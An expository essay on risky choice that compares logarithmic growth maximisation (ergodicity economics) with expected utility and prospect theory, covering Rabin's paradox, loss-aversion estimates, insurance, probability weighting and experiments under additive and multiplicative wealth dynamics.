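Consider an even bet to win 110 or lose 100. Someone with logarithmic utility and wealth x accepts if

$$(x+110)(x-100)>x^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad 10x>11{,}000\quad\Rightarrow\quad x>1{,}100$$

A growth maximiser with wealth above 1,100 takes the bet under multiplicative dynamics. Under additive dynamics, a growth maximiser takes it at any wealth, because the bet gains 5 on average. Under prospect theory with the 1992 value function, the bet is worth ½(110^0.88) − ½(2.25 × 100^0.88), or about −33, so someone with these preferences refuses it at any wealth. They would accept only if the possible gain were at least about 251. The students asked for 202, so the formula overstates the required gain here, but both figures are far above 110.

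Expected utility theory can also account for a refusal if η is high enough, which at a wealth of 100,000 means about 91. But a person with that η would also refuse any bet with an even chance of losing 770, less than 1 per cent of her wealth, however much she might win.

The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that changing the formula for u doesn't get around this, as long as u is concave. Suppose someone turns down the bet at every level of wealth. Let D be the utility of the last 100 she owns, u(x) − u(x − 100). Her refusal implies that the next 110 would be worth no more than D to her. Since u is concave, the top 100 of that 110 are worth at most ten elevenths of the whole, so if she were 110 richer, the last 100 she owned would be worth at most 10/11 of D. But she would refuse the bet at that wealth too, so the following 110 are also worth no more than 10/11 of D, the 110 after that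 no more than (10/11)² of D, and so on. However much she wins, the total gain in utility is at most

$$D\left[1+\tfrac{10}{11}+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\cdots\right]=11D$$

By the same reasoning, each successive loss of 110 reduces her utility by more than the last. The first reduces it by at least 1.1D, the second by at least 1.21D, and nine losses, 990 in all, by at least 14.9D. She would therefore refuse a bet with an even chance of losing 1,000, even if the other outcome were an infinite fortune. Almost nobody would refuse that bet, though many people would refuse the small one.

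Rabin also proved versions that require her to refuse over only a limited range of wealth, rather than at every level. If a person turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 105 whenever she has less than 350,000, then at 340,000 she must also turn down an even chance of losing 4,000 or winning 635,670.

The theorem does not count against logarithmic utility, which implies refusing the bet only when wealth is below 1,100. The growth rule has a more direct problem, because it predicts that people with ordinary savings will take the bet. In *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) offered 77 students in Rotterdam an even chance of winning 11 euros or losing 10. Anyone with logarithmic utility and more than 110 euros should accept, but 88 per cent of the students refused.

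Perhaps they gave the chance of winning too little weight. With a straight utility function, any weight below 10/21 (about 0.476) leads to a refusal, and measured weights for an even chance are often lower than that. A theory with such weights does not automatically avoid Rabin's argument, since Safra and Segal (2008) proved in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to other theories too. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the underweighting explanation by measuring the probability that each student treated as an even chance in choices between gains, which averaged 63 per cent. They then offered each student the same bet with her own figure as the probability of winning. At 63 per cent the bet gains more than 3 euros on average, but 74 per cent of the students still refused it.

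The experiment also included a pair of questions similar to Kahneman and Tversky's, with small stakes. In one, students would receive 11 euros and could then take or leave a bet to win 11 or lose 10, at close to even odds. In the other, they would receive 1 euro and choose between 10 for certain and a bet at similar odds that paid 21 or nothing. Either way, they would finish with 11 euros if they played safe and 22 or 1 if they gambled. Of the students, 78 per cent chose the safe option when the gamble involved a loss and 62 per cent when it didn't. Two students in each session played one randomly chosen question for real.

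Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that reference dependence is the true cause of Rabin's paradox. The gap between 78 and 62 per cent is evidence for this, because no function of final wealth predicts any gap. But the gap is much smaller than the 53 points in the 1979 questions, and most students still chose the safe option when no loss was possible. The researchers attribute that remaining caution to decision weights for gains. This is plausible, but it means that loss aversion explains less than their title suggests.

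### Whether outside wealth counts

The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied to Rabin in 2006 that the axioms of expected utility don't specify whether the prizes are levels of wealth or amounts of income from the gamble. If u is a function of income, a person who refuses the bet at every level of wealth has revealed only one fact about the shape of u between −100 and 110, and Rabin's argument can't go beyond its first step. Ariel Rubinstein made a similar point the same year.

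Defining utility over income preserves the axioms, but it makes zero income a reference point. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore treat utility of income as prospect theory without the decision weights. Utility of income can also explain the gift questions, but only by valuing the same final wealth differently depending on how the person got it. Most people who defend expected utility as a standard of rationality wanted to rule that out.

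*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) provides evidence on whether people leave their own money out of the calculation. The paper combined people's choices over moderate stakes in Paraguay with survey data on their incomes. If the participants couldn't save, their choices implied an average η of about 1.9, which is unremarkable. If they could spread their winnings over time, as people generally can, the implied η was in the thousands.

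A more direct method is to estimate how much outside wealth enters the decision. Steffen Andersen and colleagues did this in 2018 for 442 Danish adults whose assets and debts they could look up in official records. They gave each person an isoelastic utility function of

$$\omega W+M$$

where W is outside wealth, M is the prize and ω (omega) is the fraction of wealth that counts. Full integration means ω = 1 and complete isolation means ω = 0. Their estimate of ω was close to zero.

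Gu, Walker and Yoo (2025), in *Narrow Framing in Risk Aversion Experiments*, repeated the exercise with three Dutch experiments, two of them much larger than the Danish one. In the largest, about 2,800 people chose between gambles with prizes from 5 to 65 euros, or hypothetical prizes 150 times as large. They behaved as if they took into account less than 10 cents of every 1,000 euros they owned, or less than 5 euros of an average personal wealth of 44,000 euros. They took more of their income into account, but still only up to 7 euros of every 1,000 euros of monthly pay. The other two experiments gave even smaller figures, and the size of the stakes made no systematic difference.

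These estimates restate Rabin's puzzle more than they solve it. With 44,000 euros in the background, a logarithmic agent values an even chance of 5 or 65 euros at 34.99, one cent below its expected value. Real people are visibly more cautious than that, so a model with isoelastic utility and a moderate η has little choice but to push ω towards zero. Still, the result matters for the growth rule. Gu and colleagues estimate an η of 0.89 in the largest experiment, with 0.50 and 0.76 in the others. Someone might take the first of these as a sign of the logarithm, but it is a logarithm of the prize and not of wealth, and the prize alone isn't what grows over a lifetime. (Whether people count outside wealth also affects how we should read the Copenhagen experiments on growth.)

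A growth theorist could accept that people treat an experiment as a separate account and maximise growth within it. That would explain the choices of the students in Rotterdam, because 10 euros is a large share of the money they saw in the laboratory, but it doesn't explain the results of an experiment that Cox and colleagues published in 2013 and Bleichrodt and colleagues summarise. In that experiment, 41 German students chose between a sure sum and an even chance of 110 euros more or 100 euros less. They had a small but real chance of being paid, through an arrangement with a casino. Most took the sure sum at every level tried, from 3,000 to 110,000 euros, although someone maximising the logarithm of the experimental money alone would gamble at any level above 1,100. In India, most of a group of 30 students refused to risk losing 20 rupees to gain 30 when the sure sum was between 100 and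 6,000 rupees, although the same rule would have them gamble above 60.

Prospect theory also needs an extra assumption to explain these answers. If the reference point is zero, all the outcomes are gains, and the value function is nearly straight over such a narrow range. The theory predicts refusal if the students took the sure sum as their reference point, or if they gave the better outcome a low enough weight. Both are reasonable guesses, but the experiment doesn't establish either.

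### How well loss aversion has held up

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing little except the currency. Everyone answered every question, so this time the same people answered both gift questions, and the difference appeared in all 19 countries. Over the whole set, 12 of 13 comparisons between questions replicated, although 77 per cent of the effects for single questions were smaller than in 1979.

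The weakest part was the reflection effect, the switch from caution to risk-seeking when all gains become losses of the same size. Its five comparisons replicated in 73 per cent of cases across countries, but one replicated in only 16 per cent, apparently because respondents had no clear preference in either question. Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the answer patterns and expected utility theory for about 44. The 91 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because prospect theory allows every pattern that expected utility theory allows plus one more. Random answers would have fitted it about 75 per cent of the time.

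None of the gambles in these comparisons combines a possible gain with a possible loss, so the replication doesn't measure loss aversion. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean is 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Few features of the studies made much difference to the mean.

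Earlier reviews found less loss aversion. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists an estimate of 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles and estimates of 1.49 and 1.73 from 33 studies of how shoppers choose brands. Even 1.31 is higher than the logarithm implies at small stakes, because a growth maximiser would weigh losses that heavily only when risking about a quarter of her wealth.

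Some researchers doubt that λ measures a stable trait. In 2015 the psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart asked people to accept or reject a series of 50-50 bets, and varied the range of amounts. When gains went up to 40 dollars and losses only up to 20, as in many earlier experiments, people looked loss averse. When the ranges were equal the asymmetry disappeared, and when losses had the wider range it reversed. Walasek and Stewart argue that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen. With losses up to 20 and gains up to 40, a loss of 10 and a gain of 20 are each in the middle of their range, so they feel equally large and λ comes out at about 2.

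Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that each group had faced different bets, so the estimates of λ weren't comparable. When they analysed only the bets all groups had in common, the pattern vanished. In their reply, Walasek and Stewart agreed that λ is an unreliable measure but maintained that the range of gains and losses people experience affects which bets they accept. If André and de Langhe are right, the original experiment doesn't show loss aversion disappearing, though it does show how easily the choice of stakes can produce an estimate of λ around 2.

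David Gal and Derek Rucker, who study consumer behaviour, argued in 2018 that losses can weigh more than gains, the same or less, depending on the setting. They think much of the classic evidence doesn't separate a dislike of losing from a reluctance to act. In one of Gal's examples, most people who imagined owning a quarter minted in Denver wouldn't swap it for one minted in Philadelphia, although the swap would be free. Turning down a bet also means doing nothing. Bleichrodt and colleagues offered their main bets as a plain yes or no because earlier work had found the most loss aversion in that format. Refusals fell from 87 to 78 per cent when they promised people a payment first and then presented nearly the same bet as a choice between two options. Inertia may explain part of that fall, but it can't explain the gift questions, where neither option leaves things as they are.

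The most serious challenge to loss aversion as a general fact is that earlier studies mostly tested students. Those studies found that 70 to 90 per cent of participants were loss averse. Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) measured loss aversion in three representative surveys of the United States, using real money and 3,000 people in total. Experts predicted results similar to the earlier ones, but about half of the population were loss tolerant, meaning that they accept bets that include a possible loss and lose money on average. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which fits poorly with the idea that it is simply a mistake.

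Prospect theory can describe a loss-tolerant person by giving her a λ below 1, but this requires measuring λ for each person. The growth rule has no such parameter. Under additive or multiplicative dynamics, everyone following it would turn down a bet with a negative expected value.

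## Lottery tickets and insurance

Insurance, like an unfavourable bet, costs its buyer money on average. A growth maximiser may still want it, because it removes a risk she already bears. Bernoulli worked through an example in 1738. Caius, a Petersburg merchant, has bought goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 roubles at home. Five in every hundred ships that make the voyage at that time of year sink. An insurer charges 800 roubles to cover the cargo, although the expected loss is only 500.

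If Caius has other wealth of x, insurance guarantees him x + 9,200. Without it, he ends up with x + 10,000 if the ship arrives and x if it sinks. Under logarithmic utility he is indifferent when

$$\ln(x+9{,}200)=0.95\ln(x+10{,}000)+0.05\ln x$$

which gives x ≈ 5,043. He should insure if he has less than that and take the risk if he has more.

An insurer with wealth y ends up with y + 800 or y − 9,200, so he is indifferent when

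$$\ln y=0.95\ln(y+800)+0.05\ln(y-9{,}200)$$

This is the same equation with y = x + 9,200, so nobody with less than 5,043 + 9,200 = 14,243 roubles should sell the policy. If Caius has 3,000 roubles, he will pay up to 919 for it, and an insurer with 100,000 will accept anything above 525, so both gain at any price in between. No insurer, however rich, should charge less than 500. Bernoulli calculates that at a premium of 600, Caius should insure if he has less than 20,478 roubles, and the insurer needs at least 29,878.

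Bernoulli treats spreading a cargo over several ships as a similar kind of protection. In his example, a trader has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The trader should value the goods at 6,751 ducats if they travel on one ship and 7,033 if they travel on two. As the number of ships grows, the figure approaches the expected value of 7,200.

### Why both sides can gain

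Maximising growth gives Caius the same threshold if he makes such voyages repeatedly, with cargoes and premiums proportional to his wealth. His wealth then grows or shrinks multiplicatively, so insurance raises his long-run growth rate exactly when it raises his expected logarithmic utility.

Peters and Adamou (2015), in *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*, use a modern version of the example. A shipowner with 100,000 dollars stands to gain 4,000 from a month's voyage, but has a 5 per cent chance of losing a ship worth 30,000. For 1,800 dollars, an insurer with a million dollars will pay 34,000 if the ship sinks, which covers the ship and the lost profit.

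| Per month | Owner, uninsured | Owner, insured | Insurer, no contract | Insurer, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $2,300 | $2,200 | $0 | $100 |
| Long-run growth rate | 1.94% | 2.18% | 0% | 0.007% |

The insurer's expected gain in dollars equals the owner's expected loss. Yet the contract raises the growth rates of both parties' wealth, and would do so at any premium between about 1,728 and 2,038 dollars. This is because the same loss reduces the growth rate of a small fortune far more than that of a large one.

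Peters and Adamou also explain why insurance looks like a bad deal in the first row. If a hundred owners pool their results and five ships sink, each owner receives 2,300 dollars, whether or not their own ship was lost. The expected value is therefore what an owner would get from perfect insurance with no running costs, and any real policy looks expensive by comparison.

Peters and Adamou began studying insurance after the economist Kenneth Arrow remarked in 2014 that economic theory still couldn't explain satisfactorily why insurance contracts exist. But the puzzle in their table arises only if people maximise expected wealth, and Bernoulli had already solved it. They acknowledge that their growth formula is identical to expected logarithmic utility, and they show that a square-root function also makes a deal possible. Almost any concave function would, so the existence of insurance is weak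 evidence for the logarithm. They argue that their account is deeper because it derives the logarithm from the way wealth evolves.

Growth maximisation can explain why people buy insurance that costs more than the expected claim, but only under multiplicative dynamics. Under additive dynamics, a growth maximiser refuses any such policy. That would apply to a worker with a wage and no savings, and it would be odd if such a person had no reason to insure.

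Neither account will make Caius buy a lottery ticket that loses money on average. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays ½ on average. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected logarithm of his wealth can't exceed the logarithm of his expected wealth:

$$\left\langle\ln(x-1+\text{prize})\right\rangle\le\ln\left(x-\tfrac12\right)<\ln x$$

This holds however large the jackpot is, and he also refuses under additive dynamics. Bernoulli accepted the conclusion and thought it irrational to stake anything even on a fair game, which he called "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether".

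### Four attitudes to risk

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain this with a utility function that is concave at some levels of wealth and convex at others. Someone who thinks people maximize the growth rate of their wealth could look for a wealth dynamic that matches this function. But Tversky and Wakker point out in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (1995) that people mix caution and risk seeking over a wide range of sums, so bends in the function at particular levels of wealth can't be the explanation. Whether the probability is high or low matters more.

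Their evidence comes from the 25 students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment. The third column below gives the sure amount that the median student treated as equal to each gamble, and the last gives the equivalent amount for someone with logarithmic utility and 10,000 dollars of wealth.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median student | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | 5 | 14 | 4.98 |
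| 95% chance of winning $100 | 95 | 78 | 94.98 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −5 | −8 | −5.02 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −95 | −84 | −95.02 |

The students were risk seeking in the first and last rows and risk averse in the other two. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. Taking the gamble in the first row is like buying a lottery ticket. Avoiding the one in the third row is like buying insurance, since the median student would pay 8 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 5. In the last row, people gamble to escape an almost certain loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

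The logarithm could produce the 8 dollars in the third row only if the student's total wealth were about 150 dollars. It can't produce the 14 dollars in the first row at any wealth, because 14 dollars is more than the expected value.

The students received a flat fee, so their answers did not affect their pay. However, Tversky and Wakker cite an experiment in China by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which the real prizes were considerably larger than the participants' monthly incomes. The participants were extremely risk seeking when the chance of winning was small.

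### Weights that depend on rank

Prospect theory accounts for the fourfold pattern mainly by replacing probabilities with decision weights. The 1979 version weighted each outcome separately, which can overvalue a gamble with many unlikely outcomes. For example, a ticket might have twenty equally likely prizes, all between 99 and 100 dollars. If every 5 per cent chance had a weight of 0.13, the weights would add up to 2.6, and with the 1992 value function the ticket would be worth about 300 dollars, though it can't pay more than 100. The 1979 version avoided such results by assuming that people discard obviously inferior options before they evaluate any.

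Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, ranks the outcomes first. For gains, the weight of a prize x is

$$\pi(x)=w(\text{chance of at least }x)-w(\text{chance of more than }x)$$

and for losses the same calculation starts from the worst outcome. The weights for a set of gains can then never add up to more than 1. The function w has this form:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

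At γ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 5 per cent chance of a gain,

$$w(0.05)=\frac{0.05^{0.61}}{\left(0.05^{0.61}+0.95^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}\approx\frac{0.161}{1.222}\approx0.13$$

With the value function's exponent of 0.88, a 5 per cent chance of 100 dollars has a value of 0.132 × 100^0.88 ≈ 7.6, the same as a sure 10 dollars. Ten dollars is twice the gamble's expected value but still below the students' 14. The formula comes closer in the other three rows of the table, where it gives 77, −8.3 and −83.

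The graph of w is an inverted S. It lies above the diagonal for probabilities up to about a third and below it for higher ones, and is steepest at the two ends. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 5 per cent adds 0.13 to its weight, going from 20 to 25 per cent adds 0.03, and going from 95 per cent to certainty adds 0.21. A second-best prize therefore gets less extra weight than a jackpot. If a ticket has a 5 per cent chance of 100 dollars and another 5 per cent chance of 50, the larger prize gets a weight of 0.13 and the smaller one 0.055.

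The steepness at the ends also fits Tversky and Wakker's observation that people undervalue insurance policies that only halve the chance of a loss. Under the 1992 formula, halving a 5 per cent chance of loss removes only about a third of its weight. Under logarithmic utility, halving the chance of a small loss should be worth about half as much as removing it.

The formula overstates how much people value actual lottery tickets. It values a one-in-ten-million chance of 5 million dollars at about 70 dollars, although the expected value is 50 cents. Tversky and Kahneman say that the formula fits well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, and that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Cumulative prospect theory can therefore explain why somebody buys a ticket, but its standard parameters do not predict how much she will pay.

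Weighting by rank comes from rank-dependent utility, a theory the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. The theory has no reference point, so someone who gives the better half of the outcomes less than half the weight must give the worse half more than half, whether the outcomes are gains or losses. All 25 students broke this rule, because they gave less than half the weight to an even chance of a gain and also to an even chance of a loss.

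In *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, a blog post about Peters's work, Quiggin sees a similarity between ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility. He argues that someone who repeatedly takes extreme risks will very probably suffer even an improbable disaster eventually, which is a reason to give such disasters extra weight. The growth rule itself, however, uses the stated probabilities, and its caution comes entirely from the logarithm. Quiggin's argument also covers only rare disasters, because giving too little weight to a jackpot doesn't bankrupt anyone.

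### A wider distribution

Peters, Adamou and colleagues suggest in *What are we weighting for?* (2020) that the probability weighting curve needn't reflect any distortion of probabilities, because the experimenter and the participant may have different models of the same gamble.

Suppose the experimenter believes that a change in wealth follows a bell curve, and the participant expects the same average but twice the standard deviation. The experimenter puts 5 per cent of the probability below a point 1.64 standard deviations under the mean. That point is 0.82 of the participant's standard deviations under the mean, so she puts 21 per cent below it. Their cumulative probabilities agree at 50 per cent, and where the experimenter's reaches 95 per cent, hers is 79 per cent. Plotting her cumulative probabilities against the experimenter's gives an inverted S.

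The general formula is

$$F_w=\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(F_p)-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where F_p is the experimenter's cumulative probability, F_w is the participant's and Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. The parameter σ measures how much wider her distribution is, and μ how far its centre has moved. Peters and colleagues fitted this to the 1992 data and found μ = 0.38 and σ = 1.60. For data that Tversky and Craig Fox published in 1995, they found 0.22 and 1.41. By eye, the curves are about as good as the standard weighting functions. The first gives a 5 per cent chance a weight of 0.10, which is below the 0.14 that the students' median answer implies if the value function is straight.

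Peters and colleagues explain why the participant's distribution should be wider by assuming that she has to estimate probabilities from a limited number of observations. If an event has a true frequency of 0.1 per cent, a hundred observations will almost always include it once or not at all, so she will think it either ten times as common as it is or impossible. An event with a true frequency of 50 per cent will almost always turn up between 35 and 65 times, so her estimate will be off by a much smaller proportion.

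If she has counted n cases, the standard error of the count is about √n. As a share of the count this is 1/√n, which is larger for rarer events. Peters and colleagues assume that she dislikes surprises and so adds the standard error to each estimate, then rescales everything to add up to one:

$$w(x)=\frac{\hat p(x)+\sqrt{\hat p(x)/(T\,\delta x)}}{\int\left(\hat p(s)+\sqrt{\hat p(s)/(T\,\delta x)}\right)ds}$$

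Here p̂ is the estimated probability density, T is the number of observations and δx is the width of the intervals into which she sorts them. Rare outcomes gain proportionally the most weight, and the rescaling takes weight away from common ones. The correction shrinks as the number of observations grows and disappears with perfect information.

If one of a gamble's two outcomes has come up 5 times in 100, the standard error of each outcome's frequency is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or 0.022. Adding this raises 0.05 by 44 per cent and 0.95 by only 2 per cent. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, the rare outcome has a weight of 0.069, a modest increase. Reaching the 0.13 given by the 1992 formula would require estimating a frequency of 5 per cent from about four observations, which is impossible.

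The fits to the 1992 data don't test this mechanism, because Peters and colleagues chose μ and σ to match the data rather than deriving them from a number of observations. The value of μ is a particular problem. If the estimated distribution is symmetric, adding standard errors leaves it symmetric, so the curve has to cross the diagonal at 50 per cent. Peters and colleagues suggest that the earlier crossing in the 1992 formula may be an artefact of that formula. But their estimate of μ is more than six standard errors from zero, which also moves the crossing away from 50 per cent.

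None of these steps depends on whether wealth is ergodic. Estimation error produces the curve, and would do so equally for someone whose wealth followed additive dynamics. Peters and colleagues bring in non-ergodicity afterwards, as a motive for guarding against rare events. They argue that an experimenter who thinks about averages over many people can ignore such events, while a participant who lives through only one history has good reason not to.

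Caution could explain why people buy insurance, but not why they buy lottery tickets. A cautious person would assume that a rare disaster is more likely than it looks and that a jackpot is less likely, but the model adds the standard error to the probabilities of good and bad outcomes alike. A general dislike of surprises would cover both cases, though it has no particular connection with the growth of wealth.

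### Stated odds and sampled odds

An obvious objection to the estimation model is that participants in these experiments don't have to estimate anything, because the experimenter tells them the probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky noticed in 1979 that overestimating rare events would have the same effect as overweighting them. They set this explanation aside because they assumed that people accept the stated probabilities.

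Peters and colleagues reply that they make no such assumption. They say that a participant may doubt the experimenter's sincerity or her own understanding of the rules, and that the word "probability" means different things to different people. Peters and colleagues expect less disagreement when experimenters use concrete counts, such as 10 people out of 100. These points are reasonable, but a participant who distrusts the experimenter would surely suspect that her chance of winning is lower than advertised, which would make her value the gamble less. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, more than its expected value of 5 dollars.

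A better test is to let people learn the odds by observation, as the model supposes. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues described a set of gambles to 50 students. Another 50 learned about the same gambles by pressing buttons on a screen. Each press showed one outcome, and they could sample for as long as they liked before choosing. One choice was between 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 32 points. Among those who read the description, 48 per cent took the long shot, which resembles a lottery ticket, compared with 20 per cent of those who sampled. When the same amounts were losses, 64 per cent of the readers accepted the sure loss to avoid the rare large one, as buyers of insurance do, compared with 28 per cent of the samplers.

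Small samples explain a good part of this. The median student looked at 15 outcomes across the two options. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of winning has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the prize. Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed the gap in a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices. They found that small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when they had almost eliminated sampling error.

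The estimation model seems to predict the reverse. It implies the most overweighting for people with few observations and none for people with perfect information. The formula also gives zero weight to an outcome that never appears, because the estimate and its standard error are then both zero. In their simulations, Peters and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the error across 1,000 parallel runs, but a person living through one series doesn't have that information.

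Some people may learn caution from life and apply it out of habit to whatever odds they read, as a defender could argue. But sampling outcomes is closer to ordinary life than reading a percentage, so the habit should show up at least as clearly when people sample.

### Noise in the mind

In another group of explanations, the participant reads the correct probability but is uncertain about it because her brain records it imprecisely. She makes the best estimate she can from this noisy signal. More information from the experimenter would not remove this kind of error.

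One version assumes that the brain records probabilities as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and pulls uncertain impressions towards a typical value. A 5 per cent chance has log-odds of −2.94. Moving 40 per cent of the way towards even odds changes this to −1.77, or a probability of about 15 per cent. The same shift turns 95 per cent into about 85 per cent.

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, put several such theories into one model. A probability p produces an internal signal

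$$m=F(p)+\text{noise}$$

and the person's estimate is the average of all the probabilities that could have produced the signal, weighted by how likely she thought each one beforehand. Where F is steep, neighbouring probabilities produce clearly different signals and she can tell them apart.

Tong and colleagues prove that, when the noise is small, the average error has three parts. Estimates move inwards from 0 and 1, because no probability lies beyond those limits. They also move away from regions where the signal is precise, and towards values the person expects. The first effect is largest at 0 and 1, where the weighting curve shows no distortion, so it can't explain the curve on its own. Tong and colleagues conclude that the signal must be most precise near 0 and 1 and least precise in the middle.

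They tested this on data from 86 people who judged what percentage of the dots on a screen were a given colour, and on data from people pricing lotteries and choosing between gambles. In all three tasks the estimated precision was highest near the ends of the scale. People overestimated small percentages even in the dot task, which involves no money or risk, so a theory about wealth could hardly explain that error.

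The U-shaped precision is partly inferred from the distortion it is supposed to explain, and the model is very flexible because both the precision and the prior expectations can take almost any form. Tong and colleagues penalised the model for this flexibility, and it still fitted the dot data better than its rivals. They also ran a new dot experiment in which two ranges of percentages were especially common. The expectations they estimated for the participants followed the new pattern while the precision kept its U shape, which is stronger evidence than another good fit would have been.

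### The same pattern without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, removed the risk from lotteries. He described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes. In one lottery, 10 boxes hold 25 dollars each and 90 are empty. If the experimenter opens one box at random and pays out its contents, the participant has a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars. In what Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter opens all the boxes and pays the average, so the participant is certain to receive 2.50 dollars.

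Any value other than 2.50 for the mirror is simply a mistake. But people overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued those with many, and did the opposite for losses. The fourfold pattern was about as strong as in the lotteries, and the people who showed it most in one task also tended to show it most in the other. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call probability weighting is error in the face of complexity, meaning that people find it difficult or costly to combine many pieces into one value. (The lotteries also came as counts of boxes, which is the concrete format that Peters and colleagues recommend, and the pattern appeared anyway.)

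The growth rule doesn't change the value of a mirror, because the sure sum it pays raises wealth by the same amount under any dynamic. If people make the same mistakes with lotteries as with mirrors, the growth of wealth can't explain those mistakes.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu doubt that Oprea's participants understood the mirrors. Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 75 per cent of them got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuations of mirrors were correct or nearly correct, while the median valuations of lotteries still showed the fourfold pattern.

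Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that the questions were meant to teach, and that mistakes fell sharply as people received feedback. Even among people who had made no mistakes, the *mean* valuations of mirrors deviated in the usual direction in every task, and about three quarters of the wrong valuations erred in that direction. Simonsohn defended the use of medians in a later post, *“Complexity” 2* (2025).

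The two sets of figures are compatible, because if most people value a mirror correctly and a minority err mainly in one direction, the median will be right and the mean wrong. So risk does seem to matter for the typical person who answered every question correctly, since she valued the mirror correctly but not the lottery.

The lopsided errors are also harder to interpret than they look. If someone pays no attention and names random amounts between 0 and 25 dollars, her average answer will be 12.50, which is 10 dollars too high for a mirror worth 2.50 and 10 dollars too low for one worth 22.50. Pure carelessness can therefore produce the fourfold pattern in the averages. Careless people would tend to be careless with both mirrors and lotteries, which would produce at least some of the correlation that Oprea emphasises.

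Another experiment found that risk changes the shape of the probability weights. Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, asked 200 people to choose between gambles. About half played the gamble they chose, and the others always received its expected value. For those who received the expected value, the best-fitting weights were too high for all probabilities. For those who played the gamble, prospect theory's weighting function, which underweights likely outcomes, fitted better.

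Juechems and colleagues had predicted this from a theory in which distortion is useful. If the final comparison between two options is noisy, exaggerating the differences between small probabilities makes costly mistakes less likely. The weights that maximise average reward are then higher than the true probabilities throughout the range. To obtain the inverted S, they have to assume that people also dislike unpredictability, with a penalty that takes about 20 per cent off the value of a 5 or 95 per cent chance and 69 per cent off that of an even chance. The inverted S appeared in only one of their two experiments with real gambles. In the other, where one option was always certain, the fitted curve bent the opposite way and gave rare prizes too little weight, as the theory predicted for that set of choices.

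## Experiments that change how wealth evolves

Like most experimenters, Juechems and colleagues did not specify what happens to a person's wealth after a gamble. A growth theorist can therefore suppose that participants imagined different dynamics, which makes the growth rule hard to test. A few experimenters have avoided this problem by setting the dynamic themselves.

Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey ran an experiment with a biased coin in 2017. Participants could bet any share of their money in each round, so their wealth changed multiplicatively. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, report that the average stake was about 15 per cent, while the stake that would have given the fastest growth was 20 per cent, which is the Kelly stake at even odds for a coin that lands the right way 60 per cent of the time. Someone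 who bets 15 per cent in every round still gets 94 per cent of the maximum growth rate. But the stakes varied widely, both between people and from round to round. Someone who alternates between 5 and 25 per cent also averages 15 per cent, but gets only 68 per cent of the maximum growth rate.

Even if people consistently staked 15 per cent, this wouldn't support the growth rule over expected utility theory, because a person with η = 1.34 would choose that stake too. An experiment can separate the theories only if the same people play under different rules.

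### The same people under two dynamics

The researchers fit η separately under additive and multiplicative dynamics. If η measures a person's taste for risk, it should be about the same in both sessions. The growth rule predicts that everyone's η will be 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative one.

People are inconsistent, so the fitting has to allow for mistakes. The usual assumption is that a person picks the left-hand gamble with probability

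$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the expected utility of the left-hand gamble minus that of the right-hand one, calculated for a given η. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better gamble. A computer then finds the values of η and β that best account for her choices.

The two choices below use amounts from the first experiment of this kind, in Copenhagen. Each gamble is a fair coin toss for someone with 1,000 kroner.

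| Session | Steadier gamble | Wider gamble | η at which the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −214 or +107 | −428 or +428 | 0.65 |
| Multiplicative | ×0.82 or ×1.5 | ×0.45 or ×2.24 | 0.63 |

Someone with a fixed η of ½ takes the wider gamble in both sessions, and someone with a fixed η of 1 takes the steadier one in both. A growth maximiser takes the wider gamble in the additive session and the steadier one in the multiplicative session.

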